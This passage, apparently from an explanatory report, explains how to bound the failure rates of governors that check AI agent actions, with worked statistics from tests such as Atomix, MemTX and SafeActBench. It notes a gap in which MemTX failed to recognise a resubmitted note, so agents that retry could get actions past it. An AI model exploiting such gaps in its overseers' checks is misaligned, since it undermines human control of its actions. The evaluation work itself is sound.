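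| Trials | Failures seen | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per 10,000 actions at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 0.60% | 60 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.95% | 95 |
| 500 | 2 | 1.25% | 125 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.10% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0.01% | 1 |

These bounds are one-sided and allow a 5% chance that the true rate is higher. For Atomix's 500 emails without a leak, Mohammadi and colleagues give 0.74% because they use a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance that the rate is higher. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that works for any confidence level. Replacing 0.05 with 0.01 in the equation above gives 0.92%, the one-sided bound at 99% confidence.

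The figure of 60 failures assumes that the trials resemble ordinary actions, but every email in Atomix's test belonged to a transaction that had to abort. If only 200 of a company's 10,000 daily actions should be stopped, applying the 0.6% bound to those 200 allows about one wrong release a day.

The upper bound on the failure rate can also be low overall but much higher for the actions that matter most. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule of three applies to subgroups such as age groups. If only 50 of the 500 trials involved large payments, the failure rate for large payments could still be as high as 5.8%. With no harm in 24 episodes, MemTX could still have a true harm rate of almost 12%.

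*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm, how many patients it included and how long it followed them. The same questions apply to tests of a governor. If the shop's audit catches only half of all wrong refunds and finds none in 500 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. If fraud takes two months to appear in complaints, a two-week test may find none.

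A tester with time for 500 runs will usually learn more from running 250 different cases twice each than from running five cases 100 times each. Atomix's 500 trials, for example, show that it consistently handles five reasons for aborting, but they provide little evidence of how it would handle a sixth.

### From simulated tasks to real use

A simulation can show what a governor does when a fault occurs, but not how often faults will occur in production. Mohammadi and colleagues call their injected fault rate "a stress knob, not a production base rate". Traps make up two-thirds of MemTX's main cases, presumably a far larger share than in ordinary work.

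A company can correct for this by measuring how often each kind of fault occurs in its own logs. If *n*<sub>i</sub> is the daily number of faults of type *i*, and *r*<sub>i</sub> is the share of them that led to a wrong release in the simulation, the expected number of wrong releases a day is

Σ<sub>i</sub> *n*<sub>i</sub> × *r*<sub>i</sub>.

Suppose 40 refunds a day have a missing scan, and the governor wrongly releases 1% of them. Another 10 have a scan for the wrong item, and the governor wrongly releases 20% of those. The expected total is 0.4 + 2 = 2.4 wrong releases a day. Wrong-item scans cause most of these, although they are rarer than missing scans. The total leaves out any fault that nobody simulated, so the true number may be higher.

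Failures in a simulation are more informative than successes. MemTX's failure to recognise a resubmitted note is a design fault that could occur wherever agents can retry. Passing a test shows only that the governor handled the cases its testers thought of. *From Evidence to Action* warns against treating its results as a certificate of safety for real systems.

Simulations also tend to leave out long waits. SafeActBench gives an agent ten minutes per case, and MemTX's simulated tools always return the same values for the same request. Neither tests a refund whose evidence is missing on Monday and arrives on Thursday. The shop could add such waits by running its simulation on an artificial clock and taking each scan's delay from its past parcels, including parcels that never arrived.
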